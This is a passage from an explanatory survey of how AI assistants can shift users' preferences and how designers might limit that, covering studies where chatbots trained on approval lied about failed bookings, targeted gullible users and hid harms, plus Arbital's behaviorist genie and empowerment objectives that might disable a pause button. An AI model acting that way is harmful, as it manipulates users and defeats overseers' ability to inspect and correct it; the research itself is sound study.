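Scoring every step by the person's initial view protects Bob's original view only if he still holds it when the system learns his preferences. In that case, constant exposure to conspiracy theories now earns $-100H$ and doing nothing earns $10H$, so the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, exposure earns $100H$ and doing nothing earns $-100H$, so the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow returned to his original view, the system would draw him back to conspiracy theories, although by then he would object.

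Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It can arise when developers model someone's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy those preferences. Updating the model from time to time might not help, because Bob would report the preferences the system had been maintaining.

Scoring by the initial view does not even guarantee that the person stays the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it and score his life at −10 per step. A system that scores outcomes by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

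An assistant can also hold someone in place when nobody rewards it for doing so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user with values $V$ and an assistant with a picture of those values, $M$. At each step the assistant moves its picture a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user's current values. The user moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the assistant's picture, and a fraction $w$ towards the values that would suit current conditions. If those conditions change at a steady speed $v$, and one ignores friends and random drift, their equations imply that the user eventually trails behind by

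$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

An assistant with $\alpha = 0.2$ that updates slowly, at $\lambda = 0.05$, leaves the user five times as far behind changing conditions as she would be without it. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduces this to 1.4 times. The model assumes that conditions determine which values are best, which is doubtful for much of what people care about. Still, it shows how an assistant that only reflects a person's past values can slow her adjustment to new conditions, and people may not notice. In the model, users keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them, even when the values of both no longer suit current conditions.

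### Eight ways to choose whose view counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring a system when the person can change:

| Rule | Which view scores each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at that step | Converts Bob if the horizon is over two steps |
| Final | Hers at the end | Converts Bob even with one step |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Locks in Bob's first view; makes Derek a poet |
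| Natural shifts | Those she would have had if the system had done nothing | Makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at that step, but the system may not alter how her views develop | Usually allows only doing nothing |
| Myopic | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait; keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice; can make Derek a poet |
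| ParetoUD | Every view she could come to have, none of which may rate the policy below doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

The final rule roughly describes the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can then be rewarded for flattering its readers or hiding information from them, as long as they approve at the end. The other training methods that Carroll and colleagues place in this scheme also fit it only approximately.

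Six of the rules permit unwanted influence because each relies on a view that may not deserve trust. The system may have produced that view itself, as with the final rule, or the view may take no account of how the person will feel later, as with Derek's ambition. The two cautious rules avoid this but have serious drawbacks. Under the constrained rule, a tutor could not give a pupil a taste for mathematics that she would not have developed anyway. ParetoUD does allow influence, but any view the person could come to have can block it. Bob's original view blocks the conspiracy theories, and Diana's tired view blocks the nudge. Doing nothing always passes because it is the rule's baseline, even though Bob would score it at −100 per step once he had become a conspiracy theorist.

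ParetoUD can also permit influence that looks manipulative. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. A system can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. He would prefer this to the system doing nothing whichever view he held, so ParetoUD permits it. ParetoUD uses those views to score the results, without separately scoring how the system achieved them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people state preferences about being changed.

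All these results assume that the designer knows every view a person could have and what would lead her from one to another. In practice, the designer would have to infer both from behaviour.

### What training on approval has produced

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would learn to influence people when doing so earned approval. They mostly used Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Another language model played the users and gave each reply a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on that feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

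Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. It encouraged users who wanted permission to take drugs or steal, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. Most of this exploited wishes the users already had, but two results come closer to changing what someone wants. After a failed booking, the chatbot sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking if she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. And when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the bad consequences. More of them then tried it, enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this last setup is unrealistic.

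In another test, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot received some background on each user, which hinted at who was gullible or dependent on it. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible and −1 from everyone else. A chatbot that cannot tell users apart would average −0.96 by giving this reply, so training would teach it not to, but one that can identify susceptible users would earn +1 each time it gave the reply to one of them. This is an argument for limiting what a system can infer about its users. The limit would have to be thorough, because the researchers' chatbot still found its targets when they stopped telling it who was gullible. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that a chatbot usually knows nothing about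 the paid rater judging it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general.

When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, ordinary tests for flattery and toxicity missed the trained chatbot's harmful behaviour, scoring it the same as the original. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce this behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and became more likely to talk users out of booking.

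No real people took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the long horizons that make Bob's conversion worthwhile.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) later reused these tests, adding users who are harder to exploit to the settings that lacked them. It reports that safety training can reduce or increase the harm, depending on how researchers design the setting. So a developer cannot assume that a model that starts out safer will stay safer once it learns from its users' approval.

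In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They tested each model on five measures of harmful content, and training increased it in nine of the ten cases. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 189 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent under the same training method. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so what the model learned from simulated customers carried over to human ones. The audiences judged single messages, so the experiment could not show whether anyone's tastes had changed.

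In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, the chatbot wrote people's romantic messages word for word, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges, and told them how long to wait before sending the next. Some people who sent these messages later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

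In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Although its developers had trained it to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly, it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential for harm. Harmful potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gave ratings could explain this. The study shows that real users sometimes reward this behaviour, which researchers had mostly had to simulate until then, but it does not show that training on approval caused any of it. People may also approve because they truly want someone else to decide.

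Other researchers have given chatbots a hidden goal directly and measured the effect on people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a study by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers running on GPT-4o secretly promoted an inferior option. Participants' odds of choosing it rose five- to eightfold. If a quarter of people would have chosen it anyway, the share would rise to between 63 and 73 per cent. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the problem. The same paper cites a study of 10,101 people which found that how often a model tries to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it succeeds, so developers need to measure the effect on people as well as the model's behaviour.

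There is therefore fairly good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to exploit people's weaknesses, and that real users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. There is much weaker evidence that a deployed assistant has learned to change its users' preferences over months, because none of these studies followed people for that long.

### Setting limits on influence

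In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran reply that no system leaves preferences alone, so designers should stop looking for one. People often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. An assistant that affects tonight's choice may therefore affect later tastes, even if it only puts the soup at the top of the menu. Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but with five limits on how it changes her.

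Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system may create between her immediate wants, goals, values and sense of who she is. Reflective endorsement requires that she would not later regret the result. Bounded influence caps how far her preferences may move from what they would otherwise have been. Epistemic integrity forbids the system from making her factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what she wants. The fifth limit, empowerment, requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

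These limits give mixed results on the earlier examples. Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad he was converted, so the change passes reflective endorsement, which has the same weakness as the final rule in the table. It fails epistemic integrity if the theories are false, and that seems to be the right reason to object. Alice's case is harder. An assistant that soothes her worries about her health does well on inner coherence, because it reduces the conflict between what she craves and what she intends. It violates epistemic integrity only if it misleads her about the risks. If it just stops mentioning them and she thinks about them less, only bounded influence is likely to rule it out.

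Kanwal and Tran write the main part of that limit as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B .$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_0$ is a baseline for comparison, $d$ measures the distance between the expected preferences under each, and $B$ is the total influence allowed. Suppose the woman with the meal assistant would choose dessert from a plain menu on 40 per cent of evenings under the baseline. The assistant's suggestions raise this to 50 per cent in the first week, and it stays there. The gap is 0.1 every week, so a budget of 2 runs out after 20 weeks, although her preferences haven't changed since the first week. Likewise, a tutor who gives a pupil a lasting love of mathematics would eventually exceed any budget.

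A second cap, on the gap at any one step, is meant to limit the speed of change. As written, it limits the distance from the baseline, so it forbids a slow drift that ends above the cap but allows a sudden jump that stays below it. This would be easy to fix by comparing each week's gap with the previous week's.

Choosing the baseline is harder, because each baseline would give a different figure for the assistant's influence. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an AI tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention can be wrong for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change. They leave others to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the tolerances, and to divide preferences into layers, so a company could not yet use the five limits to approve or reject a product.

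Parts of the scheme could be tested now. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden incentives measurably shifted people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. A developer could similarly check epistemic integrity over a single conversation by asking people factual questions before and after it. To test for slower changes, a meal company could spend six months giving a random half of its customers a plain menu and the other half personal suggestions, then ask everyone to choose from the same plain menu.

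That trial would measure the average effect, which can hide a large effect on the people who most need protection. If the suggestions raised the share of evenings on which customers want dessert by 50 percentage points for 2 per cent of customers, and left everyone else unchanged, the average would rise by only one percentage point. To find those customers, the company would have to work out who is easily influenced, which a seller would also want to know.

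## Can an AI be useful without a model of people?

Designers could make customers harder to exploit by building systems that know very little about people. Some researchers have proposed keeping knowledge of minds out of an AI altogether. Others have built assistants designed to increase what a person can do, without working out what she wants.

### An AI that may not study minds

The strictest proposal is the "behaviorist genie", from Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. A genie here is an advanced AI that carries out the tasks people give it. A behaviorist genie may learn as much as it can about material objects and technology, but it may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behavior without discussing what went on inside people's heads.

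The idea was meant to prevent several dangers from AI far more capable than a meal assistant. An AI that understood its programmers in detail could deceive or manipulate them. An AI that simulated a person closely enough might create a being that could suffer, which the wiki calls mindcrime. The genie would also avoid detailed models of hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe and of its own mind. Not modeling its own mind should make it harder for the genie to improve itself.

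The article concedes that this is "a very severe restriction". It would rule out some obvious ways of teaching the genie what people value, even if the teaching were only meant to help it carry out a command properly. It would also be hard to enforce, because the designers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the genie was modelling a human or something that humans only partly affect, such as traffic, prices or the contents of a fridge. People could approve each new subject by hand, but they could not keep up if the genie proposed one every second. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented that the idea might matter one day, but seemed too improbable to work on while more urgent problems remained.

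The proposal can also fail to protect autonomy, because a crude model can be enough to exploit someone. A behaviorist genie could presumably keep the twenty dessert orders and their times, which contain no theory of the customer's mind, and a seller could still use them to decide when to send her an offer. A cap on detail would do more against elaborate deception, because a system has to work out what she believes and what would make her suspicious to deceive her that way.

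### When a good impression is poor evidence

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant called for more research on safe AI that works without modelling people, alongside research that relies on such models. Their main example is an advanced AI that designs a transit system for a new city. The planners first run it on invented city data. Its designs look sensible, and it supplies arguments and figures to support them. The planners then have to decide whether to trust it with the real city.

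Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends partly on whether the AI has a model of people. Suppose half of the transport designs an AI might produce are good, and nine in ten good designs look good to planners. If the AI knows only about transport, perhaps one in ten bad designs looks good too. A design that passes inspection is then good with probability $0.45/(0.45+0.05)$, or 90 per cent. If the AI also knows what planners like to see, it may be able to make nine in ten bad designs look good. The probability that a design is good is then 50 per cent after it passes inspection, the same as before.

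Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where the score of a student who has studied only past papers reflects how well she takes tests rather than how well she knows the material. An AI without a model of people still has some of this problem, because its developers will keep changing it until they like the results, which also favours designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, since it acts only when the developers make changes.

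They next argue that a bug in an AI's objective, such as a reversed sign, will probably do less harm if the objective is about solving puzzles than if it is about what people want. An AI that can predict which mistakes people will make, or which loopholes they will miss, also has the knowledge it would need to take advantage of them, so a small design error could make it manipulative. They add that other parties could threaten an AI that accurately represents people's values, because those parties would know what it cares about.

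These arguments are about safety, and some apply to autonomy better than others. The argument about inspection applies best. A woman deciding whether to follow an assistant's advice is inspecting that advice, much as the planners inspect the design. If the assistant knows which reasons she finds convincing, it can produce them for a bad plan as easily as for a good one, and her agreement no longer shows that the plan fits her own values. The worry about closeness to manipulation also applies directly to her, but the worries about threats and simulated minds have little to do with whether she runs her own life.

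An AI that lacks a model of people can also reduce their autonomy. It might plan a transit system that looks efficient but drops the only bus that stops near a woman's clinic, because it had no information about who needed that bus. She would have fewer ways to live as she chooses, even though nobody had predicted or manipulated her.

*Thoughts on Human Models* lists several difficulties with building useful AI that has no model of people. Most useful tasks are hard to specify without reference to what people want, and a written objective usually leaves out something they care about. Some tasks may go better with a model of people. Tasks that seem independent of people also reveal information about them. A transit system exists for passengers, so it is hard even to state a transit problem without describing them. A set of abstract puzzles contains clues about whoever wrote it, especially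 if the puzzles stand in for problems that people face.

### Oversight as a source of knowledge about people

By 2021, when Garrabrant discussed the question with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, his main reason for avoiding models of people had changed. Someone inspecting the inside of an AI might learn to tell whether it is reasoning about physics or about humans, but it would be much harder to tell whether it is reasoning about humans to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all reasoning about humans would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone.

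Shah answered that AI systems model people to varying degrees, depending mainly on the task. He was happy to see AI directed towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an existing example of AI used for science.

Garrabrant pointed out that human oversight can teach an AI about people even when its task does not require that knowledge. If people check only whether an answer in physics is right, their feedback need not reveal much about them. If they also judge how the AI reached the answer, their feedback depends on what humans find reasonable, and the AI can learn about humans from it. Shah had not appreciated this before the conversation, but he accepted it as the main drawback of the proposal. Developers who wanted to keep an AI ignorant of people would have to give up human oversight of its reasoning, and he thought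 such oversight could make AI much safer. He guessed, using figures he admitted were invented, that it might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten but add only about 1 per cent to a marketing system's.

Neither Shah nor Garrabrant expected AI without models of people to be enough on its own. Shah thought oversight was far more likely to succeed, while Garrabrant wanted research on both approaches because their risks differ in kind. Shah also doubted that a system much more intelligent than humans would stay ignorant of people. It might seek resources, find that people controlled them, and quickly learn about people.

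Shah's point about tasks is probably the most useful one for autonomy. A protein model can work almost as well without knowledge of people, but the meal assistant's task is much closer to sales, where doing the job involves learning about people. Oversight also teaches the assistant about people, because if a company pays reviewers to reject manipulative suggestions, their corrections show it which suggestions reviewers notice.

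### Removing people from the training data

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since trained the leading systems on enormous amounts of text that people wrote, mostly about people, for readers whose reactions they were trying to anticipate. Centaur's creators could therefore start from an ordinary language model.

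Developers can filter text before training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep language models from learning medicine while letting them learn biology, by removing individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Models trained on the filtered text scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models.

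In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of training data. Their stricter filter removed between 8 and 10 per cent of documents, and they saw no damage to unrelated abilities. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 further training steps. But they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

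None of these filters targeted human psychology, and there is reason to doubt that such a filter would work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. Consistent with this, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that removing text about AI to improve models' behaviour added little to the benefit of giving them synthetic examples of good behaviour. Knowledge of how people think is spread even more widely than discussion of AI. A developer could remove psychology textbooks, but novels, restaurant reviews and family arguments on forums also show how people reason, what tempts them and what hurts them. Even if filtering did work, the user's own messages would supply some of the missing knowledge.

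The closest result on knowledge of minds comes from *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, by changing a model after training. In one test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and does not look inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what the bag contains and another about what Sam thinks it contains. The researchers altered the parameters they identified as most important to such tests, except those that also mattered for language in general.

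In several models, altering as little as 0.001 per cent of the parameters clearly lowered scores on tests of reasoning about beliefs. The same change also made the models worse at repeating a passage of text and at exams in many subjects. The altered parameters help the models keep track of where words are in a text. In models that handle word order differently, Wu and colleagues found no set of parameters with the same effect. The experiment therefore seems to have damaged a general skill that reasoning about beliefs depends on, rather than a separate store of knowledge about minds.

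Successful removal would also have drawbacks. A chatbot that knew nothing about manipulation could not help someone recognise it in a controlling partner. *Position* (2026) warns that if filters can remove abstract concepts or viewpoints, censors could use them too, perhaps to remove quite different ones. An easier option for a company is not to add extra predictors of influence, such as the reward model in the British persuasion experiments, to what a chatbot already learns from text.

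### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant might know a good deal about the world and still avoid inferring what its user wants. One way is to have it increase her empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens next. In the version used by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, a person's empowerment in state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A})} I(\vec{A}; S_T \mid s).$$

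Here $\vec{A}$ is a sequence of her actions and $S_T$ is the state of the world after $T$ steps. The mutual information, $I$, is how much an observer would learn about the final state from knowing her actions, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose them. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

At each step, a woman on a three-by-three grid can stay where she is or move up, down, left or right, unless a wall or a heavy block is in the way.

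| Her position | Squares she could be on after one step | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, no blocks | 5 | 2.32 |
| Corner, no blocks | 3 | 1.58 |
| Corner, one block beside her | 2 | 1 |
| Corner, blocks on both open sides | 1 | 0 |

A robot designed to increase her empowerment will push the blocks away from her without having to know which square she is trying to reach. Empowerment depends on her control over where she goes, as well as on her being able to move. If she were in a powered chair that moved to a random square whichever button she pressed, she might end up on any of the five squares, but her empowerment would be zero.

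Du and colleagues tested this on a larger grid with a simulated person. In one set of 100 trials, the person was surrounded by four blocks that a robot could move. They compared the empowering robot with one that inferred the person's goal from their moves. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, the inferring robot succeeded every time and the person took 2.6 steps on average. When every square was a candidate, it succeeded in only half the trials. When the true goal was missing from its short list, it succeeded in 55 per cent of trials. The empowering robot always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average.

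The inferring robot failed by pushing a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block. Waiting gave the robot no new information, so it never corrected the mistake. An empowering robot would have moved the block simply because it was in the way.

They also tried the idea with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's commands but was not given the flags' location. One version was trained in the ordinary way, and the other also earned a small bonus for keeping the craft in states from which it could reach more varied positions. This bonus was a rough substitute for empowerment that was faster to compute. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the other, mostly because the second copilot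 kept the craft slow and steady.

That is a useful gain, but it is weaker evidence about autonomy. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. Some players noticed that they had less control over sideways movement. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which kept many positions within reach but prevented the player from landing.

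*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to harder problems. Its assistant learns two forecasts of the future, one that takes account of the person's latest action and one that does not, and earns more reward the more they differ, because a large difference means that the action mattered. In *Overcooked*, a game about cooking together, it scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, against 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards and 69 for one that moved at random. Scoring below the random assistant suggests that the reward-inferring method was working badly, so the comparison does not show that inferring rewards can't work. In another kitchen, the empowering assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. The partner was a program trained to imitate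 human players, and the researchers did not test the assistant with real people.

### What an empowering assistant has to know

These assistants don't model what a person wants, but they still need to model what she can do. The robot on the grid assumed that the person could step onto any free square next to her. Du and colleagues also describe a robot that controls four doors. Opening door A would not help, because the person cannot fit through it, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so the robot opens B and C. To work this out, it has to know her size. If a robot wrongly assumed that a wheelchair user could climb stairs, it might clear a staircase and leave the ramp blocked.

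Myers and colleagues' assistant learns from a person's actions instead of assuming what she can do, so it has to observe her. They measure her "effective empowerment", which depends on how she currently behaves, not on the best use she could make of her options. If she always does the same thing in a given situation, her action adds no information and her effective empowerment there is zero. A woman who ordered chicken every night would score zero, although she could have had many other dishes. The measure might therefore reward an assistant for making her less predictable, even if she likes her habits.

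Another approach counts goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power as

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $V_g$ is the probability that she would achieve goal $g$ if she had it. They set $\zeta$ to 2, which favours reliable options. A person who can be sure of achieving either of two goals has 1 bit of power. One who has an even chance at each of four goals has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$. In their small simulation, a locked door separated a person from part of a grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without guessing where the person wanted to go.

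The robot does not form beliefs about a person's actual goals, but to compute $V_g$ it must predict what she would do if she had each possible goal. Heitzig and Potham include in this prediction how reliably she chooses, what she does out of habit, which social norms she follows and how she expects others to behave. In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they state that the AI needs a model of how humans behave given their goals. They expect to get the list of possible goals mostly from statistics about people in general, so the AI would not need to collect data on one person's goals.

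That would improve people's privacy but do less to protect them from being steered, because a population-level model can be enough to persuade them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the related danger that an AI maximising their measure might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs led them to coordinate better and so achieve more of their goals. It might also disable its own pause button if it calculated that people would lose too much power without its help.

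### When more options do not help

A long menu can make it harder to get the right meal. Suppose a diner wants one particular dish from a menu of $k$. The noisy-choice formula gives her a probability of $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$ of picking it. If $\beta$ is 2, a menu of six gives her a 60 per cent chance and 1.1 bits of power. With fifty dishes, her chance falls to 13 per cent and her power to −0.2 bits, which is worse than having only one dish on the menu. Heitzig and Potham show that the best length is about $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, or six dishes in this case. An assistant that maximised empowerment in the original sense would keep adding dishes.

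But to choose the right length, the assistant has to know $\beta$. A woman who chooses carefully in the morning, with $\beta$ at 3, should see about 19 dishes. If she is tired by evening and $\beta$ falls to 1.5, she should see three or four. Heitzig and Potham allow $\beta$ to vary with the situation and suggest estimating it from observations. The assistant would then have a record of when she chooses worst, which a seller could also use.

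Some valuable choices close off others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options might discourage them from having the child. Myers and colleagues also note that a designer could reverse the sign of the assistant's objective so that it reduces someone's options, perhaps a political opponent's. So a sign error, which Kumar and Garrabrant feared in systems that model people's values, would be harmful in this kind of assistant as well.

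Giving one person more options can also leave someone else with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that helps its user can leave a bystander with less control, so that whatever the bystander does leads to the same result. For example, a robot might clear boxes from one resident's door and stack them in front of her neighbour's.

The hardest case for these measures is someone who wants fewer options. On Sunday, the meal assistant's user says she wants to skip dessert on Thursday. Suppose that with dessert on Thursday's menu, she is certain to succeed if her goal is to have it, but has only an even chance if her goal is to skip it. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, her power is $\log_2(1 + 0.25)$, or 0.32 bits. If the assistant hides the desserts, she is certain to skip dessert and cannot have it, so her power falls to zero. By this measure, the assistant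 should therefore leave dessert on the menu, however weak her resolve is, because having dessert and skipping it count as equally worthy goals.

The assistant could do better by offering her a lock on Sunday. She leaves it open if she wants dessert on Thursday and closes it if she wants to skip dessert. Whichever she chooses is now certain to happen, which gives her 1 bit of power on Sunday, although closing the lock leaves her with none on Thursday. The assistant can offer the lock without knowing which she prefers. But if she forgets to use it, the assistant has no reason to remind her of what she said about sugar.

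Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updates the weights as it learns about her. Du and colleagues also want to combine empowerment with goal inference. For the woman at dinner, let $w$ be the probability that she wants to skip dessert. Leaving dessert on the menu scores $(1 - w) + 0.25w$, and hiding it scores $w$. Judged on that evening alone, the assistant should hide dessert once it is more than 57 per cent sure that she wants to skip it. It would then overrule her on little more than a guess, which is the kind of paternalism that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

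## Can an AI keep its model of a person but be limited in using it?

An assistant that helps a woman choose her dinner will form some model of her whether or not its designers want it to. The designers can still limit how it uses that model. They can stop rewarding it for changing her tastes, penalise it when her tastes change, or restrict how far ahead it plans. They can also have it show her its conclusions or ask her before acting on them.

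### Giving no credit for changed preferences

A system that gets more reward when its users are easier to satisfy has an incentive to change what they want. A path-specific objective removes that incentive by not counting any reward the system gets by changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this method for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. Someone's political beliefs might be one example. Nobody would have to decide which beliefs a recommender should promote, because it would gain nothing by changing them.

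The method starts from a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each thing that matters and an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. Different shapes mark the system's decisions and its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to observe or control. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. For the meal assistant, one path runs from tonight's suggestion straight to tonight's sale, and another runs through the user's taste for dessert to next month's sales.

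The designer keeps the direct path and cuts the one that runs through her tastes. The training program first estimates how her tastes would develop under some default, such as a plain menu. It then scores each possible suggestion as if her tastes had developed that way, whatever the suggestion would really do to them. Let $a$ be a suggestion, $\bar{a}$ the default, $z$ her tastes and $s$ everything else. In simplified form, the system maximises

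$$E\big[R(s_a, z_{\bar{a}})\big] \quad \text{instead of} \quad E\big[R(s_a, z_a)\big].$$

Suppose that putting dessert at the top of a customer's menu for a month would lose two dollars of other sales but create a habit that brings in five dollars afterwards. An ordinary sales objective gives this plan a score of 3, so the system adopts it. A path-specific objective calculates the later sales as if her taste for dessert had not changed, so the plan scores −2 and the system rejects it.

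Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy problem in which an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10 points. A path-specific agent values the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it has no reason to push them and goes the long way. It still responds to changes it didn't cause, so if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

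They then simulated a recommender whose users grew fonder of whatever it showed them. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time, but it did not stop the drift. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed users' preferences somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing them the same topics. Similarly, if the meal assistant suggests fried chicken every Thursday because she will probably order it, she may come to like fried chicken more, even though the system isn't rewarded for changing her taste.

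A path-specific objective would also allow the half-price dessert offer at a quarter to nine. The offer exploits a weakness she already has, so it makes money without changing her tastes. Cutting the path through her tastes removes the incentive to control them, but the system still has an incentive to observe when she is tired.

The calculation also requires knowledge that designers may not have. They have to decide what counts as delicate, draw the right arrows in the causal diagram and estimate the customer's tastes. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the path-specific reward, because it describes a customer who receives the suggestions but whose tastes develop as if she had not received them. Designers have to simulate her or make further assumptions.

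### Penalising the changes themselves

Penalizing a system for changing what people want discourages such changes even when the system has no reason to seek them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that designers should estimate these changes before they release a recommender. Their method trains a model on what past users saw and chose, and uses it to simulate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. It then compares the simulated changes with changes that the designers consider reasonably safe.

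They use two baselines. One is the person's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, which they call natural preference shifts. During training, the system scores each item she picks by three sets of preferences:

$$\hat{r}(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat{r}(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat{r}(u_t^{\text{rnd}}).$$

Here $u_t$ stands for the user's preferences at time $t$, $u_0$ for her initial preferences and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for the preferences she would have under the random recommender. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty. Suppose the meal assistant's user initially valued dessert at 2, but after months of suggestions she values it at 8. After months of random menus, she would have valued it at 3. She values soup at 6 in all three cases. An ordinary system suggests dessert. With both weights at 1, the penalised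 system scores dessert at 13 and soup at 18, so it suggests soup.

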